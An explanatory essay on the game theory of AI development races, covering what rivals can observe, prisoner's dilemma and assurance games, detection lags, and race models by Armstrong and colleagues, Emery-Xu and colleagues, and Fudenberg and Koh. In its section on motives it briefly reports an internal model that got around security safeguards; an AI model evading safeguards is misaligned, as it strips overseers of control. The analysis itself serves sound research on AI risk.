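# When Visible Restraint Stabilizes an AI Race and When It Destabilizes One

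## What rivals can see in a race, and what counts as restraint

A technology race is a contest in which companies or states each try to reach a more capable technology before the others do. In the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a system that escapes control could harm the losers as much as those who built it, so each competitor may have reasons to go slower than it could. Whether it slows down depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and therefore on what it can see them doing. If one side visibly holds back, its rivals may slow down too, or they may take the chance to get ahead.

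On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay of at least six weeks, and called it "substantial" in an industry where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

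### Five things a rival might see

A rival learned from that announcement only that one training run would begin later. It might also have wanted to know how capable Anthropic's technology already was, how fast it was improving, how much work went into making it safe, and why the company had stopped. Observability means how much of this a rival can see, how soon, in what detail and how reliably. It can be high for one of these five things and close to zero for the rest.

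Capability level is the easiest to check from outside, at least for products on sale, because anyone can test a released model. Internal models are harder to check. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats this difference as a lag, in which rivals see what a firm has built only when the firm deploys it. Testing a product therefore shows the firm's capability at some earlier date, but not how fast it is developing. Two companies with equal models today may be improving at quite different rates, and comparing successive releases shows only their average pace in the past. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News reported that METR used internal data and staff interviews, which competitors do not have.

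Stopping is more conspicuous and arguably more misleading. A company can hold back one training run while continuing the research that will improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated that a six-week delay with research continuing postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this a slight underestimate. A rival that took the stop for six weeks of lost progress would be wrong by a factor of fourteen or more. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. This measure is much less visible, but the same modelling suggests it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if kept up throughout the period of fastest progress.

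Safety effort is even harder to observe. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports, based on Amodei's essay, that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend) and related projects. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this. Even an audited headcount would measure the staff assigned to safety work, not the results. It would also be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is progressing, because METR's researchers attributed much of the company's acceleration to help from AI, and moving staff would not necessarily reduce that help.

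A developer can have any of several motives for the same stop. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards, whereas Anthropic denied any such trigger. Karpf (2026) remarked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's call for a slowdown came from the company that was winning. Motive matters to a rival because it affects what the developer does next. A developer that stopped to repair a fault will resume once it has done so, while one that fears the technology itself may wait for others to join.

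### Restraint and stability

Restraint here means choosing to develop more slowly, more safely or not at all when one could go faster. A laboratory that is slow because it lacks chips is not showing restraint, though outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. Racing means developing as fast as possible. Pacing lies between racing and halting, and means advancing only as fast as safety work allows. Amodei (2026) uses the word in nearly this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to mean taking adequate time to align and safeguard models without halting their training.

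The leader is the competitor with the more capable technology, and the follower is the one behind it. The capability gap is the distance between them. A rival can reciprocate the other's restraint by also showing restraint, or exploit it by using it to gain ground.

Visible restraint stabilizes a race if it makes mutual restraint easier to sustain and disaster less likely, and destabilizes it if it does the opposite. Good intentions don't determine which effect it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that responsible practices at a leading company will encourage competitors to follow, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) found in a calibrated model that when a foreign follower keeps racing, some domestic pacing rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's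 chance of suffering one.

Most formal models express the danger as a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent chance of disaster over a year. Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one. Halting development ends the danger of training at once, but the danger from models already in use falls only as safety research progresses.

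### The same restraint in two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. A payoff is how much a developer values the outcome, counting everything it cares about.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

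A gets a higher payoff from racing whatever B does, with 4 instead of 3 if B restrains and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same holds for B. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Both developers would be better off if both restrained, because each would get 3 instead of 2.

The assurance game, which other authors call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma:

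| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now worth 4 and exploitation only 3, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, since a developer that restrains alone gets 1.

Now suppose A restrains first, in full view of B. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would get 3 from restraining and 4 from racing, so it races and leaves A with 1. In the assurance game, B would get 4 from restraining and 3 from racing, so it restrains. B sees the same restraint equally clearly in both games, but responds differently because a lead is worth more to it in the prisoner's dilemma.

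In the assurance game, A needs less confidence in B to restrain when B can see A's choice. If A and B must choose without seeing each other's choice, A should restrain only if it thinks B is at least as likely to restrain as to race. At a probability of one half, restraint and racing both bring A an expected 2.5. If A can move first and be sure that B sees its move, A needs only to believe there is at least a one-third probability that B has the payoffs of the assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma. At one third, restraint brings A 4 with probability one third and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2, the same as A would get for certain by racing first.

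People disagree about which table describes AI, and much of the usual evidence fits both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* chose the prisoner's dilemma because any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise described intense pressure not to slow unilaterally. But restraint alone is worth 1 in either table. The games differ only in what a developer would do once it was sure that its rival had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on that point. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so". Taken at face value, his answer fits the assurance game. However, a player in the prisoner's dilemma would have reason to give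 the same answer, because such a player gains when others restrain themselves.

The argument that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on states caring about their relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state values its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. A state that pauses unilaterally then loses security, whatever its rival does. But if both states advance by one unit, each gains 1 − ψ, so when ψ is below one, both are better off racing. In that case, the dilemma has to come from the safety they give up by racing.

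*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, and mutual restraint so much better than mutual racing, that even quite imperfect verification could support cooperation. In the tables above, though, the confidence that A needs depends on how much a developer loses by racing alone (4 − 3) compared with how much it loses by restraining alone (2 − 1), not on the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing. The argument therefore holds if a sole racer also faces the danger, and weakens if a sole racer expects to manage it. Both games may also be present at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

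### Repeated play with late detection

A developer that expects to meet its rival again can make its restraint conditional on the rival's restraint. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains how firms use the same logic to keep prices high without a written agreement. Each firm holds to the common price because a price cut would end the cooperation for good. Whether this threat works depends on how much firms discount later payoffs. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for nine tenths of the same payoff now. A one in ten chance each round that the race ends has the same effect.

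Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each restrains until it discovers that the other has raced, then races forever. The detection lag, k, is the number of rounds a cheater can race against a restrained rival before the rival responds.

A developer that keeps its restraint gets 3 in every round. A cheater gets 4 for k rounds and 2 ever after. The first k rounds carry a share 1 − δ^k of the total weight of all rounds, and the rest carry δ^k, so the cheater's weighted average is

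4(1 − δ^k) + 2δ^k = 4 − 2δ^k.

Restraint holds if 3 is at least as much as this, which requires

δ^k ≥ ½.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is six rounds (0.9⁶ = 0.531, while 0.9⁷ = 0.478). The limit is three rounds at 0.8 and thirteen at 0.95. In each case, rivals must detect cheating before a future payoff loses more than half its weight. The threshold of one half comes from the payoffs in the table. If exploitation were worth 6 instead of 4, the condition would become δ^k ≥ ¾, and the tolerable lag at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall to two rounds.

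Slow detection acts like impatience. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) proved this for a wide class of games in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*. If news arrives at most K periods late, the players can treat the game as K + 1 interleaved games and respond in each only to what happened in that game. Each works like a game with no lag and a discount factor of δ^(K+1) instead of δ. Cooperation that patient players could sustain with instant news therefore survives the lag if they are patient enough.

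The threat has to meet two conditions, which Ivaldi and colleagues state for price wars. It must hurt the cheater enough, and carrying it out must be in the punisher's interest. Permanent racing meets the second condition here because a developer facing a racing rival gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain with more competitors. In their pricing model, a third firm raises the lowest workable discount factor from one half to two thirds. With the same kind of lag, that would cut the tolerable delay at a discount factor of 0.9 from six rounds to three. A short lag does not guarantee restraint, because permanent racing by both sides remains an equilibrium at any lag and the theory does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

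The calculation also assumes that a response after k rounds still restores an even contest, but a head start may be decisive before then. In Gan's model of two countries that pause together, a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. One that starts cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, because its stock of computing power has grown by then. An inspector who discovers the cheating ten months after it starts is therefore in time only in the first case.

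So far the payoffs have included the risk of disaster. Modelling that risk separately, as a hazard rate, can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose that each round in which anyone races carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that ends all payoffs, and keep the discount factor at 0.9. Summed over all rounds, mutual restraint is worth 30, racing forever against a restrained rival 27.6, mutual racing 13.8 and restraint alone 6.9. This is the payoff order of an assurance game, and a developer no longer gains by cheating even if nobody ever detects it. Fudenberg and Koh find the same switch in *Racing to Ruin*. At low risk a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, and at high risk it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. Beliefs about the hazard therefore matter as much as the detection lag. A developer that believes the hazard is 2 percent would still gain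 by cheating unless its rival could detect it within eleven rounds.

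## Models in which rivals learn how far apart they are

The payoff tables above treat A and B as equals who know they are equal. Real developers differ in capability, and each sees only part of what the others can do. Several models describe how much care rivals take once they learn the size of the gap between them. In these models, rivals observe only capability and never see one another stop.

### When the best performer always wins

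*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest version. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with all values equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is c − s. The team with the highest performance builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

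A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter η measures enmity. If η is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and if η is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill counts for more when μ is larger. Skimping on safety can improve a team's performance by at most 1, which is a lot if μ is 0.5 and little if μ is 10.

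Suppose two teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The follower can win only if its safety is more than Δ below the leader's. When the leader's safety is s, overtaking therefore brings the follower almost s − Δ, while letting the leader win brings it (1 − η)s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/η.

The leader chooses this level, or full safety if the gap is larger than η. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking it.

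At an enmity of 0.9, gaps of 0.09, 0.45 and 0.9 give the leader safety levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and so disaster risks of 90, 50 and 0 percent. The leader wins in all three cases. If both teams had taken full precautions at the gap of 0.09, the leader would still have won, and expected payoffs would have risen from 0.1 to 1 for the leader and from 0.01 to 0.1 for the follower. But full precautions are not an equilibrium, because the follower could then win by cutting its safety by slightly more than 0.09.

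A team that knows only its own capability cannot adjust its safety to the gap between itself and its rivals. With two teams, it sets its safety at c/(1 + η), or at 1 if that is smaller. A capable team is careful because it expects to win anyway, so a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak.

A team that does not know its own capability or its rival's has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety therefore lowers its expected payoff by half the size of the cut. The cut also raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth ηs more than losing. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(2η), again with a ceiling of 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

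Their formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity η | Capability range μ | No capability known | Only one's own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger rises the more the teams know about each other. The first two rows fit this claim, but in the last row teams that know both capabilities (the public case) are safer than teams that know only their own (the private case). Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for low enmity and a narrow range. Risk falls faster in the private case as the range widens, because danger there requires two weak teams, while in the public case it requires only a close second. Widening the range from 2 to 10 cuts the risk by a factor of 25 in the private case and by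 a factor of about four in the public one.

Disclosure can raise or lower the risk depending on how close the two teams are, which an average over all possible pairs doesn't show. For example, with an enmity (η) of 0.9 and a leader with a capability of 1.3, the leader's safety is 0.68 and the risk is 32 percent if each team knows only its own capability. If both capabilities become public, the risk rises to 90 percent when the follower's capability is 1.21 and falls to zero when it is 0.4. Disclosure raises the risk whenever the follower has more than 1/(1 + η) of the leader's capability, which is 53 percent here, and lowers it when the follower has less.

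### When luck decides part of the race

In that model the smallest lead in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this certainty with odds. Two states, i and j, again choose safety levels, and each has a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety. State i's expected payoff is

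sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins),

and its chance of winning follows a logistic contest function:

P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)].

The parameter m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever its lead. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, and the leader's safety is again the smaller of 1 and Δ/η.

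Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions of knowledge. They prove that a race in which nobody knows any capability is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own. Whether public or private information is safer depends on m. In the example they plot, with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private up to about m = 6 and riskier above that.

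Public information is less dangerous at low decisiveness because close rivals gain less by cutting corners. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the payoffs above lead to a safety level of 2/(mη) or 1, whichever is smaller. At an enmity of 0.9, this means a disaster risk of 89 percent at m = 20, 63 percent at m = 6 and zero at m = 2. Under private information, risk falls more slowly as decisiveness falls, because a weak state that cannot see how far behind it is keeps taking risks in a race it would have given up had it known.

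In this example, the difference nearly vanishes at very high decisiveness, and both risks are 49 percent in the limit (third row of the table above). Public information is clearly worse only at intermediate decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the risk under public information peaks at around m = 20 and then declines slightly. With a wider capability range, public information remains worse even in the limit.

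Decisiveness also changes which gaps are dangerous. Solving the model for public information at an enmity of 0.9 gives these disaster risks:

| Gap | m = 2 | m = 6 | m without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0% | 62% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 17% | 0% |

At m = 6, a wide gap is still much safer than a narrow one, but no longer perfectly safe, because a reckless follower sometimes gets lucky. At m = 2, a narrow gap is safer: close rivals take full precautions, and the small danger that remains comes from followers who are well behind. The rule that disclosure makes distant rivals more cautious and close rivals less cautious therefore holds only in decisive races.

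It is hard to say whether AI is such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low while researchers are searching a wide space of ideas, and high when they are developing a new version of an existing technology or the race is in its final stages. They also expect states that foresee rapid and certain progress to believe that m is high. In their 2023 paper, they cautioned against acting on hype, since experts at the time put human-level AI decades away. Progress since then has made that estimate less reassuring. In a plain summary of the work, they observed that leading laboratories published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. This is some evidence of low decisiveness early in the race, but it is not evidence about the final stages. In the same summary, they advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model,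 including their own.

### Discouraged followers in patent races

Economists had studied visible gaps decades earlier, in models of firms competing for a patent. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can preempt its rivals. This depends on whether a follower can leapfrog, or move straight from behind into the lead. If it can't, it has no reason to spend money on a race it will lose.

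A small visible lead thus ends a patent race, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it makes the race as dangerous as it can be. The leader wins in both. The outcomes differ because a follower in a patent race has to pay for research, so it drops out once it has no hope of winning. In the AI model, the follower can remain a threat without spending anything, and the leader has to give up safety to hold it off.

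Later patent models added chance, and their results were closer to the AI results. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) likewise found in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that both firms work harder if the follower catches up. Laboratory results are mixed. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, people tried hardest when tied and least when behind, as the theory predicts. But in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted.

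Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that research in these patent-race models creates no shared risk of disaster. The models' findings about effort therefore bear on AI only to the extent that developers who try harder also take less care. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* is more directly relevant, since it finds that a follower is more likely than a leader to choose the riskier path to an innovation.

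### Followers who gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) gave such a follower a technology that could harm everyone. Two states race over many periods. Each has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, which both can see and which has some chance of rising in every period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The version at the limit of its knowledge is the most powerful and the most dangerous. A version one level lower is safer because the state understands it better, and at level 3 the danger disappears.

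Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. The follower can deploy only a version at the limit of its knowledge, which in one of the paper's examples causes a disaster in 11 percent of attempts. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 percent risk. A follower that badly wants to win, and has a fair chance of winning with its current version, takes the larger risk while it is behind and becomes more careful when it catches up, so under these conditions a tie is safer than a gap. The leader may make matters worse by deploying early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

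The opposite holds if enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is poor. The follower then waits, and the danger rises when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues show, for a range of parameters, that the product of enmity and the effectiveness of the follower's technology determines whether a gap or a tie is riskier. The gap is riskier when this product is above a threshold, the tie is riskier when it is below, and both are safe when it is very low. Where the model has several equilibria, they report the least dangerous, so real rivals could end up in a worse one.

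This agrees with the column for m = 2 above, where followers also cause most of the danger. In both models a follower has a real chance of winning from behind, which it lacks when the best performer always wins. Showing a follower that it is far behind calms it only if it concludes that it cannot win. If it thinks it can still win by taking a risk, the disclosure may lead it to take that risk.

Safety research can make disaster more likely in this model. At an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if doing so carries a risk below about 17 percent per attempt. Between 17 and 20 percent, the follower holds back while it is behind, and above 20 percent the leader holds back too. Research that lowered the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, though further reductions would lower it. Stafford and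 colleagues infer that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings reduce the risk substantially.

### When restraint serves self-interest

The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model all lie between 0 and 1, so a disaster is never worse than losing the race to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit by giving a disaster a payoff of −C, where C can be larger than the value of winning safely. In these terms, the earlier models set C to zero.

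Two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its system. Pausing removes that chance but slows the state down. The contest is again logistic, with a parameter σ that acts as the inverse of decisiveness. σ measures only luck, because one side always wins in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. W is the winner's advantage and corresponds to enmity. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, so in the terms used here their pause is closer to pacing than to a halt.

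When W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which corresponds to m = 10, a mutual pause between equals is an equilibrium once C exceeds about 1.6. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium until C reaches about 8.9, as in the assurance game. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever its rival did. If winning matters less, with W at 0.7, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses even against a racing follower once C exceeds about 1.35, because it will probably win anyway. The follower joins only if C exceeds about 3.6. At C = 2, equals could sustain a mutual pause, but with this gap the leader pauses and the follower exploits the pause by racing. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". The disaster risk is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent under mutual racing, but the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent.

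Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain, though they do not model it. A small calculation with their payoffs supports this. If both states know that the gap is 0.2 but neither knows which of them leads, a mutual pause is stable once C exceeds 0.7. If they learned who was ahead, C would have to exceed 3.6, because the follower would know that it had little to lose by racing.

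They also argue that governments increasingly see C as large. They cite polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers a loss of control several times as bad as winning is good, which the follower's threshold requires.

### How far the assumptions matter

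*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* explains why the jump in payoff at the finish line accounts for much of the danger in the first model. If the best performer always wins, a team just behind its rival can gain the whole prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety, so cutting corners is almost always worthwhile. If the chance of winning instead rises smoothly with performance, cutting corners is worthwhile only when the proportional loss of safety, divided by the proportional gain in the chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value lost when the rival wins. For example, a team should give up 1 percent of its safety to raise its chance of winning by 2 percent only if a rival's victory would destroy more than about half the value the team would get from winning itself. Smooth odds do not remove every pressure, though. A commenter on the post objects that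 developers earn money and resources from each slightly stronger model, long before anyone reaches a finish line.

Most of these models have two players, and adding players can change the effect of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with an enmity of 1 and a range of 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 10 to 22 percent. Under private information, the risk falls from 1.3 to 0.5 percent because the best of five teams is seldom weak. Public information therefore looks worse in a crowded field of this kind. If the range is only 2, going from two teams to five makes both cases far more dangerous, at about 67 percent each. In a three-state version of Stafford and colleagues' race, at intermediate levels of enmity, two leaders and one follower can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared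 Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model of a race to advanced AI, claims that its main result would hold with more players.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the loser's precautions count for part of total safety. Each side then bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, safety falls by as much as 45 percent at an enmity of 0.9.

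Both of these models keep capabilities fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. In AI the gap moves, and a leader's restraint can shrink it. In Gan's model, a follower that depends little on knowledge spreading from the leader catches up faster. Two competitors may therefore disclose a comfortable gap but be close rivals a year later, when the same openness is dangerous. Stafford and colleagues let knowledge grow, but only by chance and at the same rate for both sides.

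The model's rules also fix who knows what, whereas real developers choose what to reveal. In the limit of high decisiveness, both sides' payoffs rise with the leader's safety, so a leader that knew the gap would want to publish it if it was wide and hide it if it was narrow. A follower could then read silence as a sign that the race was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave such choices, along with espionage, to later work.

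In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, as in that of Armstrong and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once, and this is the assumption that matters most for restraint. Neither side can slow down, see whether the other follows, and speed up again if it does not. When capabilities are public, each side therefore learns only how much it could gain by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues grant that where agreements are possible, this information may instead let each state make its restraint depend on the other's.

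## Models in which rivals see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can see a rival stop and respond. The results below come from the August 2026 version, which they revised in November, according to MIT Economics' *Working Papers*.

Two firms, A and B, start level and advance at the same constant speed. Each chooses only when to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A firm keeps earning after it stops, but its profit shrinks if its rival continues. As long as either firm is developing, both face a hazard of disaster that depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero.

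### Why the race has a ceiling

Suppose A is still developing and B has stopped at the same level. If A continues for another moment, all its later profits grow by some percentage, but it also runs some risk of losing them all. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the percentage gain exceeds the risk. The ceiling is the first level of technology at which the gain no longer exceeds the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology does not pass this ceiling in any equilibrium if each firm immediately sees when the other stops and it is common knowledge that both are rational. Common knowledge means that each firm knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

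The proof starts from the last firm still running. If B has already stopped when A reaches the ceiling, A gains nothing by continuing, so it stops. If both are running when they reach the ceiling and A stops, B sees this, is now the last firm running, and stops too. A therefore keeps its current profit, with no rival ahead of it and no further hazard. If A continued instead, at best B would stand still while A advanced, and at the ceiling A already prefers stopping to that. A would do worse still if B kept moving, so it stops. The argument extends to more than two firms, since each can count on the remaining ones to stop in turn.

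In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a market, and each firm's prize also grows with its own technology. When the firms are level, further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 by enlarging the prize and 0.5 by enlarging its share, or 0.8 in all. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 0.8 at a technology level of about 3.5, which is the ceiling. The technology always advances at least to a floor of about 1.9, where a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

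By the time these firms reach their ceiling at level 3.5, the accumulated chance of a disaster is 78 percent. Both would have done best to stop together at level 1.0, where the chance is 22 percent. Beyond that level, advancing together leaves their shares of the prize unchanged, and the prize grows too little to make up for the added risk.

The two games introduced at the start thus appear one after the other in a single race. Up to level 1.0, both firms gain if both continue. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar zone, deadlock, where both sides prefer mutual racing because they think the risk is very low. From 1.0 to 3.5, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would continue even if the other stopped. Past 3.5, they are in an assurance game, where each would stop if the other did.

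Visible restraint therefore has a different effect at each stage. If A stops at level 2, B sees it and carries on to about 2.8, taking market share from A on the way. B stops immediately in response only if A stops at the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium with instant observation, either both firms stop together at the ceiling, or one stops earlier and the other later, both below it.

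A higher hazard lowers the ceiling. If the hazard were twice as high at every level, the ceiling in this example would fall from 3.5 to 1.7. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion for a race to deploy, in which firms become more willing to deploy at an expected loss as the potential catastrophe gets worse. In that model, the harm from a catastrophe enters both firms' payoffs and cancels out when a firm compares deploying with waiting. It doesn't cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because when one firm stops at the ceiling, its rival stops too, which removes the danger.

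### The cost of stopping first

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The news arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. It is always true, but it reveals only that the rival has stopped, not when. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still running.

To isolate the effect of the lag, they analyze a race that has already reached its ceiling. A firm's profit grows at rate α while the firm is developing, and shrinks at rate β while its rival is developing. The hazard λ is constant and higher than α, so each firm wants to stop if the other does. Both firms discount the future at rate r.

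Stopping together brings a firm 1/r for each unit of its current profit, since it will earn that profit forever. If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, and discounting and the hazard wear them down at r + λ. The value of racing forever is therefore

R = 1/(r + λ − α + β).

A firm that stops first is exposed until the news gets out. Its profit shrinks at rate β, and the hazard continues because its rival is still developing. When the rival finds out, it stops too, and the first firm keeps what is left of its profit for good. The value of stopping first is

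F = (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ + β)].

A firm can also wait for proof, which means that it continues to develop and stops only when it learns that its rival has done so. If the rival has in fact just stopped, waiting is worth

V = (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ − α)].

V is larger than F because the firm that waits gains α during the lag, while the firm that went first loses β.

Endless racing can sustain itself if no firm gains by stopping first, that is, if F is no larger than R. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

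(r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) = r(ω + r + λ + β).

Most terms cancel, leaving ω(λ − α + β) = rα. The minimum detection rate is therefore

ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

Fudenberg and Koh use r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 as their example. The minimum rate is then 0.05/0.75 = 1/15, which corresponds to an average lag of 15 time units. Racing forever is worth 1.18 and stopping together 10, whatever the detection rate. The other two values depend on it:

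| Detection rate | Average lag | Stopping first (F) | Waiting for proof (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

An average lag of 15 seems surprisingly long, because with a hazard of 1 the average time to disaster is one time unit. At the minimum rate, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. That is enough here because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. The result also depends on the lag being random, so that news sometimes arrives early. If every stop took the same time to become known, the longest tolerable lag would be about 2.3 time units.

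News has to travel faster when the gain from development is larger or the rivals are more impatient. It can travel more slowly when the hazard is higher, because a higher hazard reduces the value of an endless race more than the value of a short period of exposure. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the longest tolerable average lag would fall from 15 time units to 7.

At or below the minimum rate, racing forever is an equilibrium, even though both firms are rational and know it. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes ruin possible but not certain. Above the minimum rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

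Even if both firms eventually stop, they may stop too late, because each would rather stop second. At a detection rate of 1, the second firm to stop gets a payoff of 6.88 and the first gets 4.68. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first, and both remain exposed to the hazard while they wait.

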